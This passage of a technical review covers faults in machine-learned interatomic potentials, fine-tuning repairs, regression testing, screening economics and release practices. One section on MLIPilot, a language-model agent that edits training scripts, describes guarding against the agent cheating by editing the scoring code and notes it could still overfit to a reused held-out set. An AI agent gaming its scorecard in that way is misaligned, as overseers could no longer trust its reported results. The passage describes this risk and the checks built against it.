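Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, studied a fault caused by missing data in three potentials, CHGNet, M3GNet and MACE-MP-0. These were trained mostly on relaxations, in which atoms stay close to their resting positions and the forces are small. Away from those positions, they tend to predict forces and energies that are too low, as if the material were softer than it is.

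Deng and colleagues measured this softening by fitting a straight line to a plot of predicted forces against DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no softening. For each potential, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of 1,000 compounds.

CHGNet was repaired for one compound, Li₂B₃PO₈, by multiplying the model's predicted energy by a constant, which multiplies every force by the same constant. A single high-energy structure with DFT forces was enough to fit the constant. Fine-tuning the whole network on ten structures worked better.

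| CHGNet on Li₂B₃PO₈ | Slope | Average force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| One constant, fitted to one structure | 0.965 | 0.166 |
| Whole network, ten structures | – | 0.125 |

Multiplying the energy by a constant removed about three-quarters of the softening but only an eighth of the force error, so most of the error had other causes. The test structures came from simulations of the same compound, so the result doesn't show that the correction would help with others. The correction also increases the energy differences between compounds, which makes it better suited to simulating one material than to ranking many.

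Adversarial attacks on atomic positions can also supply structures missing from the training data. In Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues' experiment, retraining on structures generated by the attack worked much better than retraining on randomly displaced ones. This is good evidence that the method helps small networks that start with little data, but weaker evidence that it helps universal potentials. The attack is designed to find structures on which a committee of models disagrees, so errors that the models share would probably remain.

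### Why one round of new data may not be enough

A faulty potential is poorly suited to selecting its own new training data. Wong and Yang (2026) showed this in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, using a version of MACE-MP-0 and a liquid unlike anything in the model's training set, a mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium.

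Two training sets each contained 50 structures drawn from five nanoseconds of simulation. The first set came from simulations that used the original potential throughout. For the second, the potential was fine-tuned after every nanosecond, and the improved version was used to continue the simulation.

| Training data | Energy error (eV per atom) | Force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original potential) | 0.0212 | 0.22 |
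| 50 structures from the original potential | 0.0102 | 0.19 |
| 50 structures gathered in five rounds | 0.0058 | 0.19 |

Most of the difference appeared by the second round, when the error was 0.0060 with only 21 structures. The original potential made oxygen-hydrogen bonds too loose, so its simulations covered an unrealistically wide range of bond lengths. After one round of fine-tuning, the simulations reached more realistic arrangements that had never appeared with the original potential.

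In a later eight-nanosecond simulation, the potential fine-tuned in one round produced false reactions in which hydrogen moved from an oxygen atom to a chloride ion, while the potential fine-tuned in five rounds produced none. The two potentials had almost equal force errors, so a developer who checked only forces would have expected them to behave alike.

The comparison covers one liquid, with 22 structures in the independent test set. The five-round method also followed a single simulation for longer, which could have helped. But when Wong and Yang trained a potential on a 6.2-nanosecond simulation run with the original potential, it also generalized poorly, so length alone probably doesn't explain the advantage.

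### Changing the architecture

Developers can make a potential's forces match its energy by deriving them from the energy. In Orb-v3, this raises the score on force–energy consistency from 0.21 to 0.82. It also raises the score on a related law from 0.13 to 0.42. Under that law, moving atom A changes the force on atom B as much as moving B changes the force on A.

Other faults remain. Orb-v3 scores zero on the rotation probe with either kind of force, and the version with derived forces does slightly worse than the other version on a test of three-atom interactions.

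### Repairs that cause new failures

Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned the small version of MACE-MP-0 on molybdenum disulfide, a layered material, to predict how missing sulfur atoms move through it. They used 572 DFT results and compared three methods. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Multi-head replay trains on the new data and part of the original data at the same time, with a separate output for each.

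All three methods predicted the energy barrier for a sulfur vacancy far better than the original model did. The researchers then ran the fourteen physical-law probes and simulated a crystal of pure sulfur, which was not in the new data.

| Model | Force error on molybdenum disulfide (eV/Å) | Overall probe score | Simulation of sulfur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Higher than the other three | 0.91 | Completed 10,000 steps |
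| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| Multi-head replay | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

The fine-tuned model had the lowest force error, but it was the only model that failed. Its simulation, set to 300 kelvin, heated to almost 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps. The model still passed the probes for laws that its architecture guarantees, such as rotational symmetry, but failed those that depended on what it had learned in its original training. The new data covered only one material, so they did not keep the rest of the energy surface from changing.

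Multi-head replay protected the surface best, but its force error on the target material was almost three times that of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was the best compromise here, although its smoothness score of 0.20 was the lowest of the four models. One material and one crash test are too little evidence to tell which method is best in general, but they do show that a lower error on the target material is not enough to accept a repair.

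New releases can have similar setbacks. Between versions 1.1 and 1.2 of Meta's small UMA model, ten of the fourteen probe scores rose. The score for three-atom interactions rose from 0.04 to 0.66, and the rotation score from 0.65 to 0.91. But the score on whether a crystal's energy depends on the choice of repeating cell fell from 0.97 to zero. The ordinary average of the scores would have hidden this new fault, because it rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The probe is strict, so a zero does not necessarily mean a large error, but developers should check how large the deviation is before recommending the new version for large cells.

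A more serious setback occurred with MACE-MPA-0, which was trained on far more data than MACE-MP-0 and screens crystals much more accurately. Warford and colleagues found that it nevertheless models oxygen on metals worse than an updated MACE-MP-0 with the same architecture. The older model predicts a resting position for oxygen on all eight affected metals. MACE-MPA-0 predicts one on seven, and only one of those seven has a lower energy than the separated metal and oxygen.

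### Turning failures into regression tests

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault. Hänseroth and Dreßler propose running their probes as regression tests at every stage of fine-tuning, since the probes need no DFT. Confirmed failures can also become regression tests.

Each test should store the whole protocol: the starting structures, the quantity to compute, the DFT values and the limit for passing. A test that stores only the structures can miss a fault. For example, a retrained MACE-MPA-0 might predict the right energies for the 25 copper arrangements but still have a false barrier on a slightly different path, so the test should search for the path again. The existing calculations show that the true PBE barrier is at most about 0.02 eV, so a retrained model that still predicts 0.1 eV has failed, and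 the test may not need new DFT calculations.

Developers also need to leave part of each group of related failures out of the repair for testing. The oxygen and fluorine fault covers 40 combinations of eight metals and five adsorbates. Developers could retrain on the 24 combinations of six metals and four adsorbates, then test on the other 16. A random split would be a weaker test because it can put nearly identical structures from the same simulation in both sets. The split should also suit the repair method. A repair that fits a correction constant for each metal cannot correct a metal left out of the fit, so a fair test of that method would hold back adsorbates and surfaces instead.

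Tests of a repair should include cases that the model already predicts well. The 72 combinations that the U correction doesn't affect are useful for this, because a repair aimed at nickel and oxygen should barely change the model's predictions for them.

A retrained model can pass the old tests and still have new faults. Wong and Yang's potential reached new arrangements after one round of fine-tuning, and tests on the sulfur crystal revealed damage that tests on molybdenum disulfide had missed. Developers therefore need to search again after a major retraining and reserve some of that effort for materials the repair wasn't meant to affect. They can run the probes often, the DFT-based tests on promising versions, and the full search only on a version they expect to release.

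A test becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between repairs, because they may end up with a model that does well on those cases by chance. At least one set of cases should be held back until they have made their final choice.

### MLIPilot and its scorecard

Osaro and colleagues built MLIPilot to automatically improve training. A language-model agent edits the training script and submits it with a hypothesis, the measurement it expects to improve, and a possible side effect. The software then trains a MACE model, scores it, and restores the previous version if the change fails the acceptance rules.

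The score is

S = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of measurement i and p_i is the measured value divided by its target. For speed, where higher is better, the ratio is turned around. A lower score is better, and a model that exactly meets every target scores 1.

In a test on 7,165 small organic molecules, the best model had 95.2% of the target energy error, 98.3% of the target force error and 5.1% of the allowed energy drift in a simulation. It ran at 70 steps per second against a target of 50, a ratio of 0.714. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 0.3, its score was

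S = (3 × 0.952 + 3 × 0.983 + 1 × 0.051 + 0.3 × 0.714) / 7.3 ≈ 0.83

A low energy error could offset unstable simulations in this average, so MLIPilot also rejects any model whose errors or drift exceed four times their targets. In one round, longer training reduced the energy error but raised the drift to 6.6 times its target, so MLIPilot rejected the change.

The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, cut the energy error on the molecules from 52.0 to 9.5 meV per atom in ten rounds. It gave energy more weight in training, switched to a version of MACE that rescales its output, and chose a measure of error that is less sensitive to outliers. The next best agent, which used Mistral-24B, reached 14.3 meV per atom.

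GPT-5.5 reduced the energy error on 200 copper structures from 12.7 to 0.57 thousandths of an eV per atom. About 95% of that improvement came from its first change, which was to train the model for 500 passes through the data instead of 50. The original model had been trained too little. Osaro and colleagues did not compare the agents with an ordinary automated search over training settings, so the results don't show that language models do better than such a search.

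### Optimizing the scorecard itself

MLIPilot checks before every run that the scoring code hasn't changed, so an agent can't cheat by editing it. The agent can still overfit to the score because every round uses the same held-out structures. Osaro and colleagues acknowledge that these structures are now used to select models, so a fair estimate of accuracy would need a separate sealed test.

Chance also affects which changes the software keeps. In the copper experiment, changing the random seed worsened the score from 0.401 to 0.536, yet the software had accepted an earlier change that improved the score by only 0.005. Repeating each promising change with several seeds would help separate real improvements from chance, but it would require more training.

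The scorecard also has no test on materials outside the user's dataset, so the fine-tuned model that worked on molybdenum disulfide but crashed on sulfur could have passed. Adding the physical-law probes and a few unrelated materials would reduce this risk, but an agent that received those scores every round could eventually overfit to them too.

### Lang2MLIP and active learning

MLIPilot improves training on a fixed dataset, while the agents in *Lang2MLIP* (Li, Orimo and Charoenphakdee, 2026) also decide what data to collect. Lang2MLIP's developers work at Preferred Networks, the company that developed MLIP Detective. A user describes a material in ordinary language, and agents build starting structures and train a potential for it. After every step, a central agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reviews the data, model and test results, then decides whether to run more simulations, select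 data, retrain, evaluate the model or stop.

The test case was the layer that forms between a graphite electrode and the liquid in a lithium battery. The agents took 21 steps, trained the potential six times and used 7,526 structures. They began with single materials, moved on to pairs in contact and finished with all four layers together.

When 14 of 30 simulations of graphite touching lithium carbonate broke down, the central agent chose the worst-predicted 17.5% of snapshots from that interface for retraining, compared with 7.5% from another interface that had stayed stable.

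Li and colleagues compared the result with a potential trained once on the first 3,312 structures. Both predicted the density well, but they differed in how well they predicted the movement of atoms. With a single round of training, oxygen diffused at less than a fifth of the reference rate, and the calculated rate for lithium was negative, which is physically meaningless. After the full process, oxygen diffused about 13% too fast and lithium about 7% too fast. The potential from the full process was also trained on more than twice as much data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agent's choices and how much from the extra data.

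The reference was the company's own potential, PFP, instead of DFT. This made checking fast, but the new potential can inherit any fault in PFP, and comparisons with PFP would not reveal it. With DFT as the reference, selecting structures by their error could be slow. If the agent needs a reference value for every candidate, choosing the worst 7.5% to get 364 structures takes about 4,850 calculations.

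MLIPilot and Lang2MLIP do not start from a confirmed failure in a released potential, but a report from MLIP Detective could provide one. The repairing agent should receive only some of the related cases. A separate agent or person should keep the rest and run the new search, so that the repairing agent cannot tune the model to the tests used to evaluate it.

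## Whether acting on the findings improves screening

A laboratory can keep a faulty potential without retraining it and send the candidates that the potential probably misjudges to DFT or to another potential. *Proof-Carrying Materials* reports that this approach found 25% more stable materials in a simulated screen. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, tested related measures and found that none of them reliably saved DFT calculations. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies use different baselines and only one subtracts the resources used to obtain the extra information.

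### A risk model trained on failures

Basu and Chakraborty trained a classifier, the risk model, to predict CHGNet's force failures. They trained it on 15,000 materials and tested it on 10,000 others. Its AUC was 0.938, which means that a randomly chosen failure has a 93.8% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pass. The 20% of materials with the highest scores were all failures.

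A failure is again a force above 50 eV/Å predicted by CHGNet, apparently on the same kind of artificial structure as in the DFT check. The classifier therefore predicts CHGNet's output, which a laboratory could get exactly by running CHGNet once on the same structure. The DFT check showed that this output is a poor guide to error.

The force limit doesn't identify stable materials either. In a simulation of 10,000 materials, 57% of which were stable, Basu and Chakraborty accepted a material if its predicted force was below the limit.

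| Rule for accepting a material | Share of all materials accepted | Share of stable materials accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CHGNet's force is below the limit | 68.3% | 67.6% |
| MACE's force is below the limit | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Either force is below the limit | 71.2% | 69.8% |
| Both forces are below the limit | 16.0% | 15.2% |

If the rules had picked materials at random, the two columns would be equal on average. All four did slightly worse than that.

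Sending the 20% of materials that the risk model rated riskiest to DFT raised the recall of the CHGNet rule from 67.6% to 78.0%. But DFT determines the label of every material it checks, so checking a random 20% would have recovered about a fifth of the stable materials the rule missed and raised recall to 74.1%. The risk model's choices therefore account for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points gained.

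The reported rates also imply that CHGNet had already accepted about 60% of the materials that went to DFT. If the risk model identified CHGNet's failures perfectly, as the first test suggests, it would have sent none of those materials to DFT.

### Where the 62 extra materials came from

The main result comes from a simulated search for thermoelectrics, materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. The pool had 647 candidates with suitable band gaps, of which 488 were stable according to DFT.

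| Protocol | Stable materials found | Unstable materials accepted | DFT runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet alone | 244 | 63 | 0 |
| CHGNet or MACE | 253 | 65 | 0 |
| CHGNet or MACE, plus DFT on random candidates | 296 | 52 | 130 |
| CHGNet or MACE, plus DFT on the riskiest candidates | 306 | 53 | 130 |

The number of stable materials found rose from 244 to 306. Adding MACE accounted for 9 of the 62 extra materials. Running DFT on randomly chosen candidates added 43, about 70% of the gain, and choosing the candidates by risk instead added another 10.

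The risk model's lead of 10 stable materials over the random protocol may be due to chance. The two potentials together missed 235 stable materials, and a random draw of 130 candidates would include 47 of these on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The random protocol recovered 43 and the risk model recovered 53, both close to this average. The study reports only one count for each protocol, so it doesn't show whether the difference would persist over repeated draws.

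A simpler rule, running DFT on 130 rejected candidates chosen at random, would probably have done much better. The two potentials rejected 329 candidates, and 71% of those were stable, so the rule would have recovered about 93 stable materials and brought the total to about 346. But all 65 unstable materials already accepted would have stayed on the list.

This rule works so well because three-quarters of the pool is stable, compared with about 15% of the test set in Matbench Discovery. In a more typical pool, most rejected candidates would be unstable, so running DFT on them would rarely find a stable material.

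### Measuring the DFT that a screen saves

Sevi and Laulainen, of the Paris company Altrove, started from a screen that already uses DFT. They grouped candidates by chemical system, meaning the set of elements they contain, such as manganese, sodium and oxygen. A potential ranks the candidates within each system by formation energy, and the same top fraction of every system goes to DFT. The goal is to find a required share R of the near-hull materials, which they define as those within 0.025 eV per atom of the hull.

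They measured success by the share of DFT calculations avoided:

S_R = 1 − C/N

where N is the number of candidates and C is the number of different candidates that need DFT before the screen reaches recall R. Any DFT spent on testing the potential counts towards C, but a candidate that is both tested and selected counts once.

For example, take four chemical systems with 50 candidates each. In three of them, all the near-hull materials rank in the top 20%. In the fourth, the ranking is poor, and the laboratory has to check the top 50% to find them. Because the same fraction applies to every system, it checks the top 50% in all four. That takes 100 calculations, so S_R = 1 − 100/200 = 0.50.

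Now suppose the laboratory first runs DFT on ten random candidates from each system and correctly identifies the bad one. It sends all 50 candidates in that system to DFT and only the top 10 in each of the others, for a total of 80. If the test had required no extra calculations, S_R would have risen to 0.60. But of the 30 test candidates in the good systems, only about 6 would already be among the top 10s. The other 24 are extra calculations, more than the 20 the diagnosis saved, so the total is 104 and S_R falls to 0.48.

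The main pool had 1,147 structures in 15 chemical systems from the Materials Project, and the potentials were MACE-MP-0, CHGNet and Orb-v3. The pool was small, and five systems supplied 78% of it. MACE-MP-0 and CHGNet were trained on data from the Materials Project, so their training data probably included many of these materials. Reliability tests might help more with new candidates, where the potentials are likely to be wrong more often.

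The measure can only compare methods after the fact, because finding the smallest fraction that reaches 90% recall requires DFT results for every candidate. A laboratory therefore couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

### Three reliability measures that did not improve the screen

**Novelty detection** measures how far a structure is from the training data, using the potential's internal description of atoms, and needs no DFT. It separated 1,225 Materials Project structures from 300 four-element GNoME structures almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.995 to 1.000. But it correlated only weakly with the size of the energy error (0.32 for MACE-MP-0, 0.16 for CHGNet and −0.10 for Orb-v3).

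Novelty was more useful for deciding which chemical systems to examine first. In a wider set of 35 systems, a potential ranked a system badly in five cases. Examining the ten most novel systems would have found three of these cases, compared with an average of 1.4 for ten random systems. It would have missed the manganese–sodium–oxygen system, which looked ordinary but which the potentials ranked badly.

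Calibration used ten DFT results per system to correct the predicted energies. Sevi and Laulainen checked each correction by the share of candidate pairs, pooled over all systems, that the potential put in the right order. Adding one constant per system raised this share by about 1.5 percentage points but had no effect on the screen, because it left the order of candidates within each system unchanged.

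A correction with a separate constant for each element can change the order of candidates. It improved the pooled share by 3.2 points for MACE-MP-0 and 3.5 for Orb-v3, the largest gains of any correction. At 95% recall, however, it reduced DFT savings by 3.3 points for MACE-MP-0 and 2.2 for Orb-v3, even without counting the calculations used to fit it.

If the screen ranks by distance from the hull instead, such a correction cancels out, provided the laboratory applies it to every phase. A candidate and the mixture of phases it competes with contain the same number of atoms of each element, so both energies change by the same amount.

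Each audit used the ten DFT results, which give 45 pairs of structures, to estimate the share of pairs that the potential orders correctly. A case counts as unsafe if the true share for the whole system is below 75%. The audits flagged unsafe cases about 85% of the time and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of safe ones. These rates come from repeated sampling of only five unsafe cases, so they may not hold for other chemical systems.

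When an audit found a system unsafe, the laboratory sent all of its candidates to DFT. The table shows how this changed the share of DFT calculations saved, in percentage points. "On average" means mean recall over 200 random audits reached the target, and "reliably" means at least 95% of the audits reached it.

| Required recall | MACE-MP-0 | Orb-v3 | CHGNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on average | −3.3 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
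| 90% reliably | −6.4 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 95% on average | +3.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| 95% reliably | −2.0 | −4.5 | −1.6 |

In a pool of this size, losing 3.3 to 4.1 points means 38 to 47 extra DFT calculations. The laboratory audits every system, but only one of the 15 was unsafe.

Both positive results come from that one system, manganese–sodium–oxygen. Its near-hull materials ranked so low that reaching 95% recall without an audit required many DFT calculations in every system. But about 15% of the audits missed the problem, so the benefit disappeared when the laboratory needed to reach its target reliably. The gain for MACE-MP-0 also became a loss of 13.0 points when every system had equal weight, and a loss of 9.1 points when the screen ranked materials by distance from the hull.

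### Wrong property or too high a price

An audit could fail to help because it measures something that doesn't matter for the screen, or because it requires too much DFT computation. To separate these explanations, Sevi and Laulainen also used the audit to choose the best of the three potentials for each chemical system. They compared this with using Orb-v3, the best single potential, for every system.

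They then replaced the audit with two hypothetical oracles that always give the right answer and require no computation. The pairwise oracle identifies the potential that orders the most pairs correctly in each system, and the deployment oracle identifies the one that gives the best screening result there. Both differ from the DFT oracle, which checks a single prediction.

| Method of choosing a potential | Change in DFT saved at 90% recall | Change at 95% recall |
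|---|---|---|
| Ten-sample audit | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Pairwise oracle, free | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Deployment oracle, free | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The deployment oracle shows that choosing a potential for each system can help a little. The pairwise oracle loses even with perfect, free information, so the share of correctly ordered pairs is the wrong measure in this screen.

A potential can score higher on the pairwise oracle and still be worse for screening. Suppose one of 20 candidates is near the hull. Potential A ranks it last but orders the other 19 perfectly, so it gets 171 of the 190 pairs right, or 90%. Potential B ranks it first and orders the rest at random, so it gets about 55% right. Testing candidates in B's order finds the material with one DFT calculation, while A's order takes 20.

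The problem also occurs outside materials science. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) found that many common measures of how well a model estimates its uncertainty don't match the value of decisions based on those estimates.

Sevi and Laulainen next ranked candidates by predicted distance from the hull, using only MACE-MP-0 and CHGNet. The pairwise oracle now gained 1.1 points at 90% recall and 4.1 at 95%, where it matched the deployment oracle. The audit was therefore measuring a useful property, but the audit itself still lost 5.0 points at 90% recall and 1.8 at 95%.

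This time, the cost of samples gave the audit a net loss at every size from two to ten samples per system. The audit picked the better potential 56% of the time with two samples and 75% of the time with ten, but paying for more samples reduced the gain from even a perfect choice. At 95% recall, that gain was 2.8 points after the cost of two samples, 1.4 after five and −1.0 after ten.

Changing the ranking helped far more than any audit. At 95% recall, ranking by distance from the hull instead of formation energy raised the share of DFT calculations saved from 27.3% to 42.6% for MACE-MP-0. Ranking by exact DFT formation energies would have saved only 27.4%, so even a perfect potential would have barely improved the original screen. The first set of results is also limited evidence about current practice, since many screens, including the one that Matbench Discovery simulates, already use distance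 from the hull.

A larger test used 250 other chemical systems and a preregistered plan. The laboratory audited a system only if the three potentials disagreed strongly about its ranking, a check that requires no DFT. Disagreement helped predict where switching potentials would be useful, with a rank correlation of 0.22 at 95% recall. The full method changed DFT savings by −0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.72 to +2.47. The interval rules out a large benefit in this pool but not a modest one.

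### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Proof-Carrying Materials* | Sevi and Laulainen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | CHGNet with no DFT | A potential's ranking, with DFT on the top candidates |
| Measure of success | Stable materials found | DFT saved at the same recall |
| Cost of extra DFT | Reported next to the gain | Subtracted from the gain |
| Definition of failure | A predicted force above 50 eV/Å | Under 75% of pairs in the right order |
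| Pool | 647 candidates, 75% stable | 1,147 structures in 15 chemical systems |

The studies disagree mostly because they use different baselines. A screen that starts with no DFT will almost always find more stable materials if it adds 130 DFT runs. Sevi and Laulainen asked whether using DFT to test the potential helps more than running it directly on candidates. The closest comparison in *Proof-Carrying Materials* is between the risk model and random DFT, where the advantage is only 10 materials and could be due to chance. Neither study gives good evidence that its reliability information improved the screen.

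Both studies are also retrospective. They replay a screen on materials that already have DFT results, and neither used its method to choose new calculations.

### When more information is worth its cost

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the choice between accepting a candidate, rejecting it and running DFT first.

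Let a stable material be worth 1, let an attempt to make it cost c, and let p be the probability that it is stable. Without more information, the laboratory should attempt the material if p is at least c. A DFT run can help in two ways. If the laboratory would have rejected the candidate, DFT might reveal that it is stable, which is worth p(1 − c) on average. If the laboratory would have attempted it, DFT might prevent a wasted attempt, which is worth (1 − p)c. The value of a perfect test is whichever of these is smaller:

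V = min{p(1 − c), (1 − p)c}

If the test costs k, it can pay off only when

k/(1 − c) < p < 1 − k/c

If an attempt costs 0.5 and a DFT run costs 0.05, DFT is worthwhile only for candidates with a probability of stability between 10% and 90%.

The same calculation shows when a known fault should change a decision. If the potential implies a 95% chance that a candidate is stable, DFT is worth 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, less than it costs. Suppose a search then finds that the potential overestimates stability in this family of materials, and the true chance is 60%. DFT is now worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the laboratory should run it. If the fault lowers the chance only to 92%, DFT is worth 0.04 and the laboratory should still skip it.

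The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the candidates given a 70% chance of being stable should be stable. Kang and colleagues obtained them by training a classifier on a potential's output for the unrelaxed structure, then adjusting it with DFT results from a random 5% of the pool.

The first analysis used the Matbench Discovery materials to compare ways of choosing candidates for full relaxation when the budget covers only 10% of them. Relaxing the most promising candidates first gave at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing all of them, because the laboratory would have attempted those anyway. Relaxing the candidates closest to the cut-off gave 76–78% of that benefit.

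For choosing which candidates to check with DFT, the probability band did better for all seven potentials than the usual practice of checking every candidate that the potential places on or below the hull. After deductions for DFT calculations and attempts, the band gave 58 to 66 hits per 1,000 candidates and the usual practice gave 47 to 64. However, the classifier was trained on about 100,000 existing DFT results, and the comparison doesn't deduct anything for producing them.

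This result is more favorable than Sevi and Laulainen's, partly because the information takes less work to collect. One random sample calibrates the whole pool, whereas the audits needed separate samples from every chemical system.

Kang and colleagues also ran a prospective test, which the other two studies lack. They generated 8,000 new candidates, registered their forecasts and ran about 2,100 new DFT calculations. The share of stable materials was 5.7% in the random samples, and the forecasts overstated it by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Using a few hundred DFT results from the new pool largely removed this error. The benefit of relaxing candidates was smaller than predicted for four of the five potentials tested, although many of the shortfalls were within sampling error.

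The test also included the 100 remaining candidates that the method, using Orb-v3, rated most likely to be stable. DFT calculations placed 98 of them on or below the Materials Project's hull, but only 52 remained there after the researchers added competing phases from Alexandria, a larger database. An increase in the number of candidates found to be stable may therefore partly reflect competing phases missing from the hull.

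### A risk in mixing DFT with model predictions

Sending only some candidates to DFT can make a ranking worse. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which molecular structures to send. A small network estimates the potential's error on each structure from the positions of its atoms, and the structures with the highest estimated errors go to DFT. The cut-off is set so that the error on the remaining structures stays, on average, below a chosen limit.

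At one such limit, the method sent 57.8% of structures to DFT. To meet the same limit, random selection had to send 71.6%, selection by disagreement among three potentials had to send 61.9%, and selection with perfect knowledge of the errors had to send 54.4%. The network did best where the potentials shared an error, which disagreement among them cannot reveal.

But on one of the three datasets, the mixture of DFT and predicted energies was worse than the predictions alone at identifying each molecule's lowest-energy shape. A potential often makes a similar error for every shape of the same molecule, so the errors cancel when the shapes are compared. Correcting only some of the energies removes that cancellation. A laboratory comparing several crystal structures of one compound could have the same problem, and would be safer using DFT for every structure whose predicted energy is close to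 the lowest.

### Applying this to a search for failures

A search is worth running if the probability that it finds a useful fault, multiplied by the resources saved by acting on it, exceeds the resources the search uses. In the earlier example, a potential wrongly passes 2,000 oxides because it predicts their energies slightly too low. If everything that passes goes to DFT, the fault wastes 2,000 calculations. A search that takes 200 DFT calculations would, on average, save more calculations than it uses if it had more than a 10% chance of finding the fault, assuming that the laboratory could then correct the energies with little extra work.

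In a campaign one-twentieth the size, the same fault would waste only 100 calculations, and the search would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to succeed. The search could still be worthwhile if many laboratories shared the result. This is an advantage of testing a widely used potential once instead of auditing every chemical system in every campaign.

The value of a finding also depends on what a laboratory studies. A laboratory that only screens bulk crystals has no reason to act on the false barrier for carbon monoxide on copper, but one that simulates copper catalysts might change the interatomic potential it uses.

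Nobody has yet tested whether acting on a failure found by a language-model agent improves a screen. The risk model in *Proof-Carrying Materials* was trained on force limits, and the audits by Sevi and Laulainen used random samples. A direct test would give two groups the same potential, candidates and DFT budget, tell only one group about the confirmed failures, and count the search that found them against that group's budget.

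## Deciding whether and how to release a model

A laboratory can judge a fault by how it affects the lab's own work, but a developer releases the same potential to people who screen crystals and people who simulate catalysts. None of the public release documents for five well-known families of potentials (Matlantis-PFP, UMA, MACE, Orb and MatterSim) makes testing by language-model agents a condition of release or credits an agent with finding a fault. Developers may have internal rules that they don't publish.

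### Findings that changed a release

Preferred Networks comes closest to planning such tests. Charoenphakdee wrote in August 2026 that the company is building an internal benchmark for Matlantis-PFP. It will cover long simulations, reaction energies and defects, check for anomalous behavior, and include cases that current potentials get wrong. Charoenphakdee gives no pass mark and doesn't say that a bad result would delay a release. The company announced version 9 on July 16 (Matlantis, 2026), a month before it published the *MLIP Arena* results, so early users had to decide whether to use it without those results.

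*Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that changed a release. While developing the models, researchers at Orbital Materials plotted the energy of pairs of identical atoms against the distance between them and found false kinks in the curves. The same models predicted heat conduction in small crystals well, so tests on crystals alone would have missed the fault.

Rhodes and colleagues suspected the training data, OMat24. Removing the most extreme 0.4% of structures, and then 2.8%, helped but left large kinks. The only complete fix was to drop every structure made by randomly displacing atoms, which was 45% of the dataset. Orbital Materials trained its released OMat24 models on the rest. The researchers were dissatisfied because the discarded DFT results were valid, and they don't know whether other model designs need the same treatment.

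Orb-v3 was also influenced by outside researchers, who had found that Orb-v2 predicted heat conduction poorly, sometimes failed to settle molecules onto surfaces, and let the total energy drift in simulations. In response, Orbital Materials gave Orb-v3 a smoother energy surface and included versions that derive forces from the energy. The best new version's error score for heat conduction on Matbench Discovery was 0.21, down from 1.73. The company still released faster versions that predict forces directly, but it recommends against using them for simulations that must conserve energy.

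The history of MACE-MP-0 shows why developers need to test repairs. According to ACEsuit's *MACE-FOUNDATION models* (2024), version 0b improved the repulsion between close atoms, and version 0b2 improved stability at high pressure. Version 0b3 then fixed some of 0b2's problems with crystal vibrations. ACEsuit does not guarantee that these newer models are better than the original in every case.

Meta retired the first small UMA model over a basic physical error. The model card that accompanies Meta's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025) lists a bug in the model's extensivity, the property that two separate copies of a system have exactly twice the energy of one. Meta archived the model and directs users to version 1.1 or 1.2.1, but they can still download the old weights. The entry for version 1.1 in FAIR Chemistry's *UMA changelog* doesn't mention the bug, so someone who read only the changelog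 would not learn why to upgrade.

Meta also doesn't explain why it recommends version 1.2.1 over 1.2. One possible reason is a related fault. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that version 1.2 scored zero on a test of whether a crystal's energy depends on the choice of repeating cell.

At least one company publishes its release requirements, but they apply to a port of an existing interatomic potential. Tenstorrent's *TT-Atom* (2026) runs that potential, UMA, on the company's own processors. Tenstorrent releases an update only after the code passes tests of accuracy, memory use, speed and installation on that hardware. The accuracy test checks that the port's results match UMA's, so a port that reproduced all of UMA's faults would pass it.

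### How developers state limits

On the installation page for *MatterSim*, Microsoft describes the potential as designed for bulk materials and warns that results for surfaces and interfaces may be qualitatively right but are not suitable for quantitative analysis. The catalog description omits this warning and advertises accurate predictions across the periodic table, at up to 5,000 kelvin and 1,000 gigapascals. A user who found the model there could easily apply it to a catalyst surface without seeing the warning.

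FAIR Chemistry's *UMA Models* gives more specific notes for each training set. The main catalysis set contains no oxides, and the set for carbon capture covers only the adsorption of carbon dioxide and water. A chemist can act on these notes, but several are only warnings to be careful, with no estimate of the error.

A program could enforce some of the limits in the model card for *MatterGen*, Microsoft's model for generating crystals. These limits exclude noble gases, radioactive elements, elements with an atomic number above 84, and unit cells of more than 20 atoms. The element limits reflect what Microsoft removed from the training data, so they don't show where the model fails among the remaining elements.

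None of these notices describes a particular confirmed failure. Google DeepMind's *Known Issues* for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them, has a better format to copy. One entry lists the processors that produce obviously bad structures and the software setting that prevents it. Another gives the two code versions between which the program mishandled certain atoms with two-letter symbols, such as chlorine and bromine. These details let users work out which old results to repeat.

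### The certificate in *Proof-Carrying Materials*

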